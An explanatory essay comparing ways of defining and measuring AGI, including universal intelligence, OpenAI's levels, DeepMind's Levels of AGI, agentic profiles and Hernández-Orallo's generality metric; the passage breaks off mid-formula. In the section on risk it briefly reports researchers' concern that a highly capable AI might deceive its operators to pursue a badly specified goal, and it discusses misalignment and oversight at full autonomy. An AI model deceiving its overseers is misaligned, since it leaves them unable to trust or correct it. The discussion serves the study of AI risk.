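# Separating generality from performance in definitions of AGI

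## What AGI, breadth and depth mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is designed for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. A narrow system remains narrow however well it does its task. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means a general system that outperforms all humans.

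Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI began with a small community who still wanted to build thinking machines during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when the field was at a low point. Those researchers expected machines to surpass people eventually, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". Today, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser, many people who say AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, because the early ones could already do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the field, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to learn from the entire internet first. They disagree partly about how a system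 should learn, but some of the wider confusion comes from using one word for two quantities.

Depth, or performance, is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated level. Breadth can't be measured until someone sets that level. A chatbot may be very broad if the level is that of an average adult with no training in the task, but hardly broad at all if the level is that of a working professional.

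AlphaFold and the first version of ChatGPT show how much a system's breadth and depth can differ. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence far more accurately than any biologist working by hand, but it cannot answer a letter or add up a bill. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, could draft a letter, explain a poem, write a short program and describe the French Revolution. It did all of this passably but made frequent mistakes, and a competent specialist would have done better at nearly every task. Which of the two seems more intelligent depends on whether one is judging by depth, where AlphaFold is ahead, or by breadth, where ChatGPT is. Musser makes the same point with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and treats the level of intelligence as a second dimension, independent of generality.

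A ladder is a scheme that ranks systems on one ordered scale, while a grid places them on two separate scales, usually breadth and depth. A grid can place AlphaFold high on depth and ChatGPT high on breadth without ranking either above the other, whereas a ladder has to rank one higher or tie them.

### Universal intelligence, the most exact ladder

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gave the ladder its most rigorous form. The two computer scientists collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and took from them a common core, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". That phrase includes both depth and breadth, and the formula they built on it merges the two into one number. Shane Legg later co-founded DeepMind and helped to write its two-scale scheme.

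The setting is a game of turns. An environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time. Almost any puzzle, exam or job fits this form, since the rewards can stand for whatever counts as success. The measure is then

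$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- π (pi) is the agent: any rule that takes the history of the game so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is one environment: a rule that gives the odds of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose odds a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
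- V, with π above it and μ below, is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, averaged over all the ways the game might go. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of that environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits a weight of about one in a million.
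- Σ (sigma) is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards over every environment in E, and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments are weighted because E is infinite, and equal weight can't be spread over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a sensible person would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Simple environments carry most of the weight, and agents that expect simple patterns do well in them.

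Legg and Hutter then placed some agents on the scale. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, also scores very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments. The weight is small because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to write down. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions earned rewards after which observations ranks above Deep Blue. AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that picks the best action in every environment given what it has seen, and no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter could not say where people belong, so even this scale, the most exact available, has no marked human level. They noted that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and that some learning algorithms might not score far below it.

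No one can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter proposed approximating the measure by testing agents on randomly generated environments. They also conceded that which of two agents ranks higher can depend on the choice of reference computer, though they expected the effect to be small for highly capable machines.

They still had a good reason to want a single number. An agent's score does not depend on how other agents perform, so a researcher can compare any two agents on one scale, from the most trivial learner up to AIXI. This helps people developing algorithms tell whether a new version is better than the old one. With two numbers they often couldn't tell, because the new version may be deeper but less broad.

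### What a total leaves out

A weighted total can give a specialist and a generalist the same score. Suppose there are three tasks, each with a weight of one third and scored from 0 to 1. A specialist scores 1 on the first task and 0 on the other two, for a total of 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. A generalist scores 1/3 on all three, for a total of 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3.

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Total | Tasks at 0.3 or better | Tasks at 0.9 or better |
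|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Generalist | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 0 |

The last two columns measure breadth at different levels, and they give opposite rankings of the systems. Suppose task A is breaking into well-defended computers, and only a near-perfect attacker does any damage. Then only the specialist is dangerous. Suppose instead that the damage takes three steps in a row, one from each task, and that each score is an independent chance of success. Then the specialist always fails, while the generalist succeeds one time in 27. Which system is more dangerous depends on what the threat requires, so it can't be determined from the total of 1/3.

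Equal weights are a simplification, and Legg and Hutter's own weights would usually break this tie. But other weights produce other ties. If the specialist's task had a weight of one quarter, the specialist would tie with a generalist that scored one quarter on everything. Deep Blue's very low total likewise doesn't show that it could beat a world chess champion. Legg and Hutter would not count this as a fault, since they set out to measure general intelligence and Deep Blue has almost none. It becomes a problem when someone uses a measure of general intelligence as a measure of danger.

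Psychologists faced a version of this problem when testing people. Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became the standard, wanted each person's report to show results in the separate areas alongside the overall IQ.

### OpenAI's five stages

Companies have used ladders too, of a much looser kind. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had shared a scale of five levels with its staff. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a document that Bloomberg reproduced:

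1. Chatbots: AI with conversational language
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

No level on the scale is labelled AGI, an omission Goldman (2024) raised in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later presented this as an advantage. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes him as saying in January 2025 that, for each of the five levels, you can find people who would call it AGI, and that he hoped the levels would be more specific than a yes or no.

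The steps measure different things. Moving from chatbots to reasoners mostly adds depth. Moving to agents adds autonomy, which is how much a system does without human direction, as distinct from what it can do. The last step mostly adds breadth, since an organization does many kinds of work. A system can also skip steps. AlphaFold cannot hold a conversation, so it has never reached the first step, but it arguably belongs on the fourth because biologists use it in designing drugs.

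OpenAI seems to have stopped using its five-level scale in public, though it may still use it internally. Windows Central reported in December 2024 that Altman had indicated the company had reached the second level with its reasoning model, and the January 2025 interview appears to be the last time he cited the levels. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, reported that by August of that year he was saying the term AGI was not useful. OpenAI used the term again on September 3, 2026, when it released its model GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared that claim with the older definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

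The charter's definition is closer to a grid than the five stages are. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the definition into breadth across kinds of work and autonomy in doing it. The phrase "outperform humans" adds a requirement of depth. The same article notes that the launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. In August 2026, OpenAI's homepage described AGI more loosely as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which sets no minimum for breadth or autonomy.

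### Human percentiles

Terms like "human-level" and "outperform humans" need a rule for comparing a machine with people, usually a percentile. A system at the 90th percentile of a group does a task better than 90 percent of the group's members. Google DeepMind's grid defines most of its depth levels by percentiles of skilled adults.

A program's percentile depends on who is in the comparison group. If 50 of 1,000 adults belong to chess clubs, and a program beats the other 950 but loses to every club player, it stands at the 95th percentile of adults but at the bottom of club players. Legg and Hutter describe an early example from intelligence testing. When Lewis Terman of Stanford brought Alfred Binet's French test to the United States, he had to revise it because the age norms for French children did not correspond well with American ones. The choice of group is critical when assessing a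 danger such as hacking. Most adults cannot break into a computer, so a program that beats 95 percent of them may still be no threat, while one that beats half of all professional attackers is clearly dangerous.

Percentiles also do not rise evenly with skill. American IQ tests fit scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts the 50th percentile at 100, the 90th at about 119, the 99th at about 135 and the 99.9th at about 146. Moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile therefore takes about 19 IQ points, while moving from the 99th to the 99.9th takes about 11, even though that is a gain of less than one percentile point. If an AI system's raw skill rose at a steady rate, its percentile would barely change below the human range, rise quickly through the middle and slow down near the top. The scale ends at the best human, so AlphaFold and a successor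 ten times as accurate would have the same percentile.

Legg and Hutter rejected IQ-style scoring for machines on similar grounds, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the spread of machine performance changes as technology advances. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence, bases his measures on task difficulty instead.

The date a forecaster gives for "dangerous AI" may depend on whether they use a ladder or a grid. With a ladder, they will tie danger to a rung and ask what year AI reaches it. With a grid, they could give one date for the first system deep enough to be dangerous in a single field, such as cyberattack or biology, and another for a system that is both deep and broad. Those dates might be close together or many years apart. If they are far apart, a single forecast of AGI could be a poor guide to either.

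## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In 2007 Shane Legg helped combine breadth and depth into one number. In November 2023 he and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating them separately. Their paper, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), rates a system on how well it performs and on whether it is narrow or general. They presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024 and revised it in September 2025.

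### Six principles

The DeepMind researchers began with nine existing definitions of AGI and looked at the strengths and weaknesses of each. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, often shows only how easy it is to fool people. Definitions that require consciousness are impractical, because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. OpenAI's charter offers a possible yardstick in economic value, but some tasks that call for intelligence have no clear price. From this review they drew six principles for any useful definition:

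1. Capabilities, not processes. What counts is what a system can do, not whether it thinks as people do or has feelings.
2. Generality and performance. A definition needs both.
3. Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. A robot body adds to a system's generality, but AGI does not require one.
4. Potential, not deployment. A system that could do a job counts even if law or custom keeps it out of the workplace.
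5. Ecological validity. Test tasks should resemble real tasks that people value, even if they are harder to score automatically.
6. The path to AGI, not a single endpoint. The model here is the scale of driving automation, which runs from level 0 to level 5 and gives regulators and carmakers a shared vocabulary.

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig claimed that AGI had already arrived, basing the claim on breadth. Morris and colleagues, who require performance as well as generality, reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct is not yet good enough for its breadth to count. Because their framework has several levels, they did not need to reject older definitions outright. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at "Emerging AGI", the lowest level for general AI. Legg's own definition, a machine that can do the cognitive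 tasks people can typically do, fits "Competent AGI", one level up. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter to "Exceptional AGI", two levels above that. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what the machines can do and disagree only about which level should be called AGI.

### The matrix

The scheme is a table with six rows for performance and two columns for generality, narrow and general. A system in the general column must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

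| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson, Jigsaw's detector of toxic comments, PaLI (which answers questions about images), and the best language models on some tasks | not yet achieved |
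| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, and the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | artificial superintelligence (ASI), not yet achieved |

Morris and colleagues call the placements approximate. They renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they thought described the level better, but kept the cut-off at the 99th percentile.

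"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English. Level 1, Emerging, instead compares the system with an unskilled person. It therefore covers everything from an unskilled person's performance to just below the median skilled adult's, so a model could improve a great deal without leaving that level.

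Level 0 is a label for things outside the performance scale, not the lowest point on it. Musser's pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but calculator software is at Level 0 because it is not AI. The people on Mechanical Turk are also at Level 0, though they may be highly skilled. Assigning this level based on how a system works is hard to reconcile with the principle of ignoring processes, but this matters little for ranking AI systems.

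Performance and generality are no longer fully separate at the highest level, superintelligence. Morris and colleagues expect that a superintelligence might do things no person can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. It would by definition outperform all humans at those tasks, and it would also do a wider range of tasks than any system at a lower level.

### What counts as "most"

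General systems are better at some tasks than at others, so a system earns a level by reaching that level's cut-off on most cognitive tasks. A Competent AGI must be at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of them, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, so they rated the models Emerging AGI overall.

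"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most", and the choice can move a system by two levels. Suppose a system scores at these percentiles of skilled adults on ten tasks: 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 60, 55, 52, 40 and 20. If "most" means at least half, the system needs five tasks at a given level. It has five at the 90th percentile or better, so it is Expert. If "most" means 80 percent, it needs eight tasks. It has eight at the 50th percentile or better, so it is Competent. If "most" means 90 percent, it needs nine tasks, but its ninth-best score is at the 40th percentile, so it is only Emerging.

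In general, let *n* be the number of tasks and *q* the share of them that counts as "most". Sort the scores from best to worst and find the score in position

$$k = \lceil q\,n \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The level of that one score is the level of the whole system.

| "Most" means at least | Position of the deciding score | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 90 | Expert |
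| 60% | 6th | 60 | Competent |
| 80% | 8th | 52 | Competent |
| 90% | 9th | 40 | Emerging |
| 100% | 10th | 20 | Emerging |

Even the everyday meaning of "most" is too imprecise. If it means strictly more than half, the system needs six tasks and drops from Expert to Competent.

The rating also depends on how the testers divide the work into tasks. Suppose they split the weakest task into two, perhaps by treating spoken and written negotiation as separate skills, and the system scores 20 on both. With eleven tasks, the sixth-highest score decides the rating at 50 percent, so the same system falls from Expert to Competent. At 80 percent, the ninth-highest score decides it, and the system falls from Competent to Emerging.

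All the other scores can change without affecting the rating, as long as they stay on the same side of the cut-offs. With "most" set at 90 percent, raising the score of 40 to 50 would raise the system's rating to Competent, while lowering both scores of 99 to 55 would leave the rating unchanged. Yet those two scores may be the ones that matter for safety. If one of them is for breaking into computers, the system outperforms 99 percent of the people who have that skill, whatever its overall rating.

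### Why there is no test or pass mark

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open which tasks a test of generality should include, what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They name no benchmark because designing one is immensely complex and should involve people from many organisations and disciplines. They also think no fixed list would be enough, since nobody can write down everything a general intelligence might do. They therefore want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, including open-ended ones that a person may have to judge.

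"Levels of AGI" sets no pass mark because it treats the right threshold as an open research question. It expects the threshold to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100 percent, because people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. However, the same passage says that a system passing the majority of the benchmark at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. The ten-task system would be Competent or Expert under the majority standard, but probably Emerging under the stricter one.

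"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people in the comparison group may use tools, perhaps including AI. Its example is a self-driving car. Comparing the car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative if most drivers have them. The same question arises for hacking. Professionals already rely on automated tools, so an AI system that beats an unaided attacker might add little to what an equipped one can do.

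These are reasonable grounds for caution in a first proposal. A developer also shouldn't set the pass mark alone, since its own models would be tested against it. But without a task list and a pass mark, two careful people can apply the scheme to the same results and disagree by two levels without either making a mistake.

### Six levels of autonomy

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from performance and generality, because the same model can answer questions on request or run for days on its own. They describe autonomy by how a person and an AI system work together.

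| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI level at which it is likely | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | a person does everything | sketching with pencil and paper | none needed | existing risks only |
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and automates the dull parts | a grammar checker | Competent Narrow AI | loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | summarising documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
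| 3: Collaborator | a person and AI work as equals | training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI | mass job loss, widespread ennui |
| 5: Agent | AI acts fully on its own | an autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or ASI | misalignment, concentration of power |

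"Expert" is level 3 on the performance scale and level 4 on the autonomy scale, and it means something different in each. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

Narrow systems usually need a higher performance level than general ones to reach the same level of autonomy. An AI acting as a consultant, for example, could be an Expert Narrow AI or an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues explain that general systems perform unevenly, so a model that is Emerging overall may be Competent or Expert at the task for which someone consults it. This explanation is sensible, but it also means that a system's overall level is a weak guide to how people will use it, because they will use it for what it does best.

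More capable AI "unlocks" higher autonomy without making it compulsory. A driving school may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving cars are available, and a company might build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. The table is less helpful about giving a system more autonomy than it can handle. The definition of level 5 autonomy assumes that the AI behaves as intended without constant oversight and knows when to consult a person. Exceptional AGI is therefore the point at which full autonomy is likely to work well. Someone could hand control to a weaker system years earlier, and the risks would begin then.

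### What the levels imply about risk

Morris and colleagues link different risks to different levels. They expect harm from all narrow systems, and from general ones below Expert, to come mainly from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, they expect AI to become a practical substitute for workers in more and more industries, causing economic disruption and job loss, while plain mistakes become less of a problem. They think extreme risks, including threats to human survival, are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and ASI. A system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. They also worry that the first country to build ASI could gain a large military advantage.

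These are judgements in a position paper, and the researchers call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level. The paper also gives a reason not to read the list as a timetable in which extreme danger arrives only with Exceptional AGI, at least two levels beyond Competent AGI and possibly many years later. The order in which a system acquires skills may matter for safety, and a system that learned a great deal of chemical engineering before it was any good at ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

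The overall level does not depend on which task gets which score. Suppose the ten-task system scores 99 on chemical engineering and 20 on ethical reasoning. Swapping those two scores would leave its rating unchanged under every meaning of "most". However, the system with the higher chemistry score might help someone make a poison, while the other would be of little use for that.

The expectation about human misuse concerns the source of the harm rather than its size. A criminal using a superhuman hacking program would be misusing a narrow system, which the scheme places among the cases where people are the main source of risk, but the damage could still be enormous. The paper doesn't deny this, but it puts the words "extreme risks" next to the highest general levels, so a reader looking only for those words could miss the danger from narrow systems.

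Whether an AGI test should include dangerous skills such as deception or advanced biochemistry is controversial. The DeepMind researchers lean towards including them, since most such skills also have good uses, and suggest running the tests in isolated environments. They add that a public test could help malicious developers train systems for those skills. Anthropic, another AI developer, had just published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a system's dangerous capabilities. The researchers propose adding test items that match the policy's safety levels, so that safeguards could depend on particular skills rather than on the system's overall level.

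### Generality in degrees

The two columns make generality look like a yes-or-no property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that it comes in degrees, and that nobody can forecast a system's likely impact without knowing how narrow or general it is. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is at Carnegie Mellon University, and Iason Gabriel works at Google DeepMind himself. They propose five levels of generality above a null level, G.0, for a system that can do no task in any domain:

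- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call on different abilities, such as language, logic and creativity
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks

The objection applies more strongly to the matrix than to the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, and that range can be any size. The matrix reduces it to two columns, so a program that plays every board game shares a column with one that plays only chess.

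Generality is one of four scales in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme. Autonomy runs from A.0, for a system that acts only as someone dictates, to A.5, for one that needs no oversight at all. Goal complexity, from GC.0 to GC.5, rises as a system moves from one simple aim to breaking a large goal into many sub-goals and balancing them. Efficacy, from E.0 to E.5, is how much a system can perceive and change its surroundings. Together, the four scores make an "agentic profile":

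| System | Generality (0–5) | Autonomy (0–5) | Goal complexity (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Waymo car is an example of how these scales help in thinking about danger. It is less general than ChatGPT-3.5, but it drives on real streets where a mistake can kill someone, so it scores two levels higher on both autonomy and efficacy. The DeepMind matrix would class it only as a narrow system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ChatGPT-3.5 are equally general, but Claude scores higher on every other scale, partly because it can operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that a developer can change a model's profile by adding tools or memory, without changing the underlying model. They would also scale oversight with autonomy,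 from periodic review for tightly restricted systems to continuous monitoring with a means of override for highly independent ones. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are contained, its abilities are limited and it is robustly aligned.

Their scheme also has a gap, because none of its four scales measures depth. AlphaGo plays Go better than almost any human, but its scores don't reflect this. Its efficacy is low because a Go board is a closed world, and its generality is low because Go is one game. A very weak Go program with the same design could get nearly the same scores. The generality scale also uses terms such as "master" and "operate successfully" without defining how well a system has to perform, so it lacks the cut-offs that the DeepMind matrix has.

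Efficacy also combines into one number how much control a system has and whether its environment is simulated, reachable only through people, or physical. A system with complete control over a simulated world and one with slight control over physical objects both score E.3, although they call for different safeguards. A specialist and a generalist can tie on a single scale in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as rough guides that need refinement for each use.

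Definitions can use still more scales. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, group existing tests of agents under five dimensions, including autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and learning and adaptation. In the DeepMind matrix, the ability to learn new skills is part of what makes a system general. Giving learning its own scale would make sense if a system could be broad without being good at learning.

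### An audit of the definition

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) assessed whether five kinds of AGI definition, including DeepMind's, could settle a public dispute, rating each low, partial or high on five criteria. Levels of AGI scored high for making generality a requirement and for being explicit about autonomy. It scored partial on the other three: whether someone could turn it into an agreed test, whether it specifies the standard of comparison, and whether its verdicts stay comparable over time.

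The audit finds that the standard of comparison linking percentiles to levels needs further specification. For example, Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better images than most people can draw. But Expert means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and most people cannot draw well. An image generator that outperforms most of the public may rank in the middle of a group of working illustrators, or below all of them. The same mistake would matter more in a rating for hacking or biology.

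"Levels of AGI" suggests that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users do not know how to write prompts that bring out its best work. It calls for tests that approximate what ordinary users get, although one of its principles is to rate potential rather than deployment. Ordinary users' results are useful to a company buying software, but they could be badly misleading for judging danger, since an attacker may be very good at writing prompts.

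The levels receive a partial score for stability because there is no fixed procedure for revising them or choosing tests. The change from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" was harmless, but Aguilera Briones was still using the old name in 2026. If DeepMind had lowered a cut-off instead of renaming a level, people could have placed the same system at different levels depending on which version they had read. The audit also records that the laboratory that wrote the definition has an interest in how its own systems rate, that nobody is responsible for certifying ratings, and that there is no outside appeal. Aguilera Briones adds that this interest does not make the definition wrong.

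The high score for generality seems generous. By the audit's own rule, a definition gets only a partial score if someone can choose or adjust the tasks when applying it. The DeepMind scheme has no task list, so whoever applies it must choose one, and splitting a single task in two lowered the level of the invented system above. Aguilera Briones wrote the audit's criteria and did all the scoring alone, and says the method still needs independent testers. The scores apply to one purpose, settling claims that AGI has arrived, and the criteria would carry different weights for other purposes. For example, a definition meant to trigger safeguards should trigger them early, even if that means some false alarms.

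### Where current models stand

The published ratings are too old to be evidence about the models of 2026. The September 2025 revision still lists ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini under Emerging AGI, and still discusses language models as of September 2023. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel read the scheme as placing systems from about 2024 at the same level.

DeepMind researchers, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Legg, returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). They call the levels a first step and propose a test protocol that compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The paper illustrates the protocol with three hypothetical systems, not with Gemini or any other real model. The researchers also consider existing benchmarks insufficient for a reliable assessment. If they are right, any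 official level given to a model at that time would have rested on weak evidence.

Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023 as Emerging AGI, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they put current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI. The misreading is understandable because the best language models appear twice in the matrix, as Emerging in the general column and as Competent in the narrow column for a few tasks such as short essays. The rules allow a sufficiently uneven system to appear in both columns, so people can quote whichever entry suits their view of AGI.

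### One grid or two ladders

The DeepMind matrix has six levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general, and it ranks systems by performance within each column. This makes it closer to two separate rankings than to a grid in which generality and performance vary independently. Two rankings are still better than one, since nobody has to rank AlphaFold, a narrow system, against ChatGPT, a general one.

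The levels for general systems, however, partly recombine generality and performance, because a system must perform better on most tasks to reach a higher level. If "most" means at least half, a system at the 99th percentile on 40 percent of tasks and at a beginner's level on the rest is rated Emerging AGI, the same as a system at a beginner's level on every task, even though the first might be able to do serious damage in several fields.

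More columns would help, and researchers have built such grids for smaller domains. *OS-MAP* (2025), a test for AI agents that operate computers, crosses five levels of automation with three scopes of generalisation, giving fifteen cells. But it measures performance by how far an agent can work without human intervention, which Morris and colleagues would call autonomy. Its levels could therefore rank an independent agent above a system that does excellent work under supervision.

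There is another way to separate the two quantities using only the definition that Morris and colleagues already give. Testers can report a separate range of tasks for every level. For the invented system with ten tasks, the report would look like this:

| Level reached | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging or better | 10 of 10 |
| Competent or better | 8 of 10 |
| Expert or better | 5 of 10 |
| Exceptional or better | 2 of 10 |

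Filling in this table doesn't require deciding what "most" means, and a reader with a pass mark in mind can still find the matching level. Similarly, Morris and colleagues recommend that developers describe a model's mixture of levels in its model card, the document that accompanies a release, so that users and policymakers know how uneven the model is. To judge how dangerous the model is, those readers would also need the names of the tasks, because the two tasks at the 99th percentile could be chess and poetry or chemistry and hacking.

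## Hernández-Orallo's measures of capability and generality

Under DeepMind's scheme, a system's level can change when testers split one task into two or compare the system with a different group of people. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, has tried to remove both problems. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of tasks with a scale of difficulty. A system's capability is how far up the scale it gets, on average. Its generality is how completely it covers the tasks below that point. Researchers can calculate both numbers for a single person, rat or program without testing any others, provided they can measure difficulty independently. This generality is different from the range of tasks in DeepMind's matrix, and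 the two measures can give conflicting results.

### Why even scores are a poor guide

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use two invented agents to explain why a system's generality can't be measured by how much its scores vary across tasks. Each agent takes six tasks of four questions and gets 15 of the 24 questions right, an average of 0.625. The first scores 0.75 on three tasks and 0.5 on the other three, for a variance of 0.016. The second scores 1 on three tasks, 0.75 on a fourth and 0 on the last two, for a variance of 0.203. Judged by variance, the first agent is far more general.

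The conclusion changes once the difficulty of the questions is known. The second agent is consistently good at easy questions, and its success rate falls sharply as they get harder. The first agent is about as unreliable on easy questions as on hard ones. It also failed every question in one of four subject areas, but this gap was not visible in its scores because the six tasks mixed the subjects.

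Variance works as a measure of generality only if a score of 0.75 means the same on every task, the tasks match the real divisions between subjects, and the tasks are about equally hard. Test designers often make the difficulty similar by dropping questions that everyone passes or everyone fails, since those don't tell people apart. But on a test with questions of every difficulty, even a perfectly consistent agent would have a high variance, because it would pass all the easy questions and fail all the hard ones.

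### What difficulty means

A difficulty function gives each question, or item, a number. Researchers can base the number on the item itself, such as the size of a maze, the noise in an image or the number of things to remember. They can also base it on how well others do on the item. In a chess tournament, for example, an opponent's difficulty can be its average score against everyone else.

Unlike the first method, the second makes an agent's result depend on other agents. This is a particular problem with software, because anyone can change which items count as hard by adding a hundred copies of one odd program to the comparison group.

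A more ambitious approach defines difficulty in terms of computation. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates. With logarithms to base 2, each extra unit of difficulty doubles the number of steps. A task's difficulty is undefined until someone sets the tolerance for error that determines what counts as acceptable.

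The difficulty of a single item is harder to rate. Most people would agree that 30 + 0 is an easy sum, but Hernández-Orallo asks how anyone could say that the letters "gabcdef" are easier to sort than "gdaefcb" without assuming a particular sorting method. He concludes that an item's difficulty makes sense only relative to a task with very many items, because a program could memorise the answer if there were only one.

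### The curve, its area and its spread

The next step is to plot an agent's success rate at each difficulty, with difficulty on the horizontal axis. This is the agent characteristic curve. For most agents it starts high on the left and falls towards the right, though real curves are often ragged. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

- *h* is the difficulty.
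- ψ(*h*) (small psi) is the agent's success rate on items of difficulty *h*, from 0 to 1.
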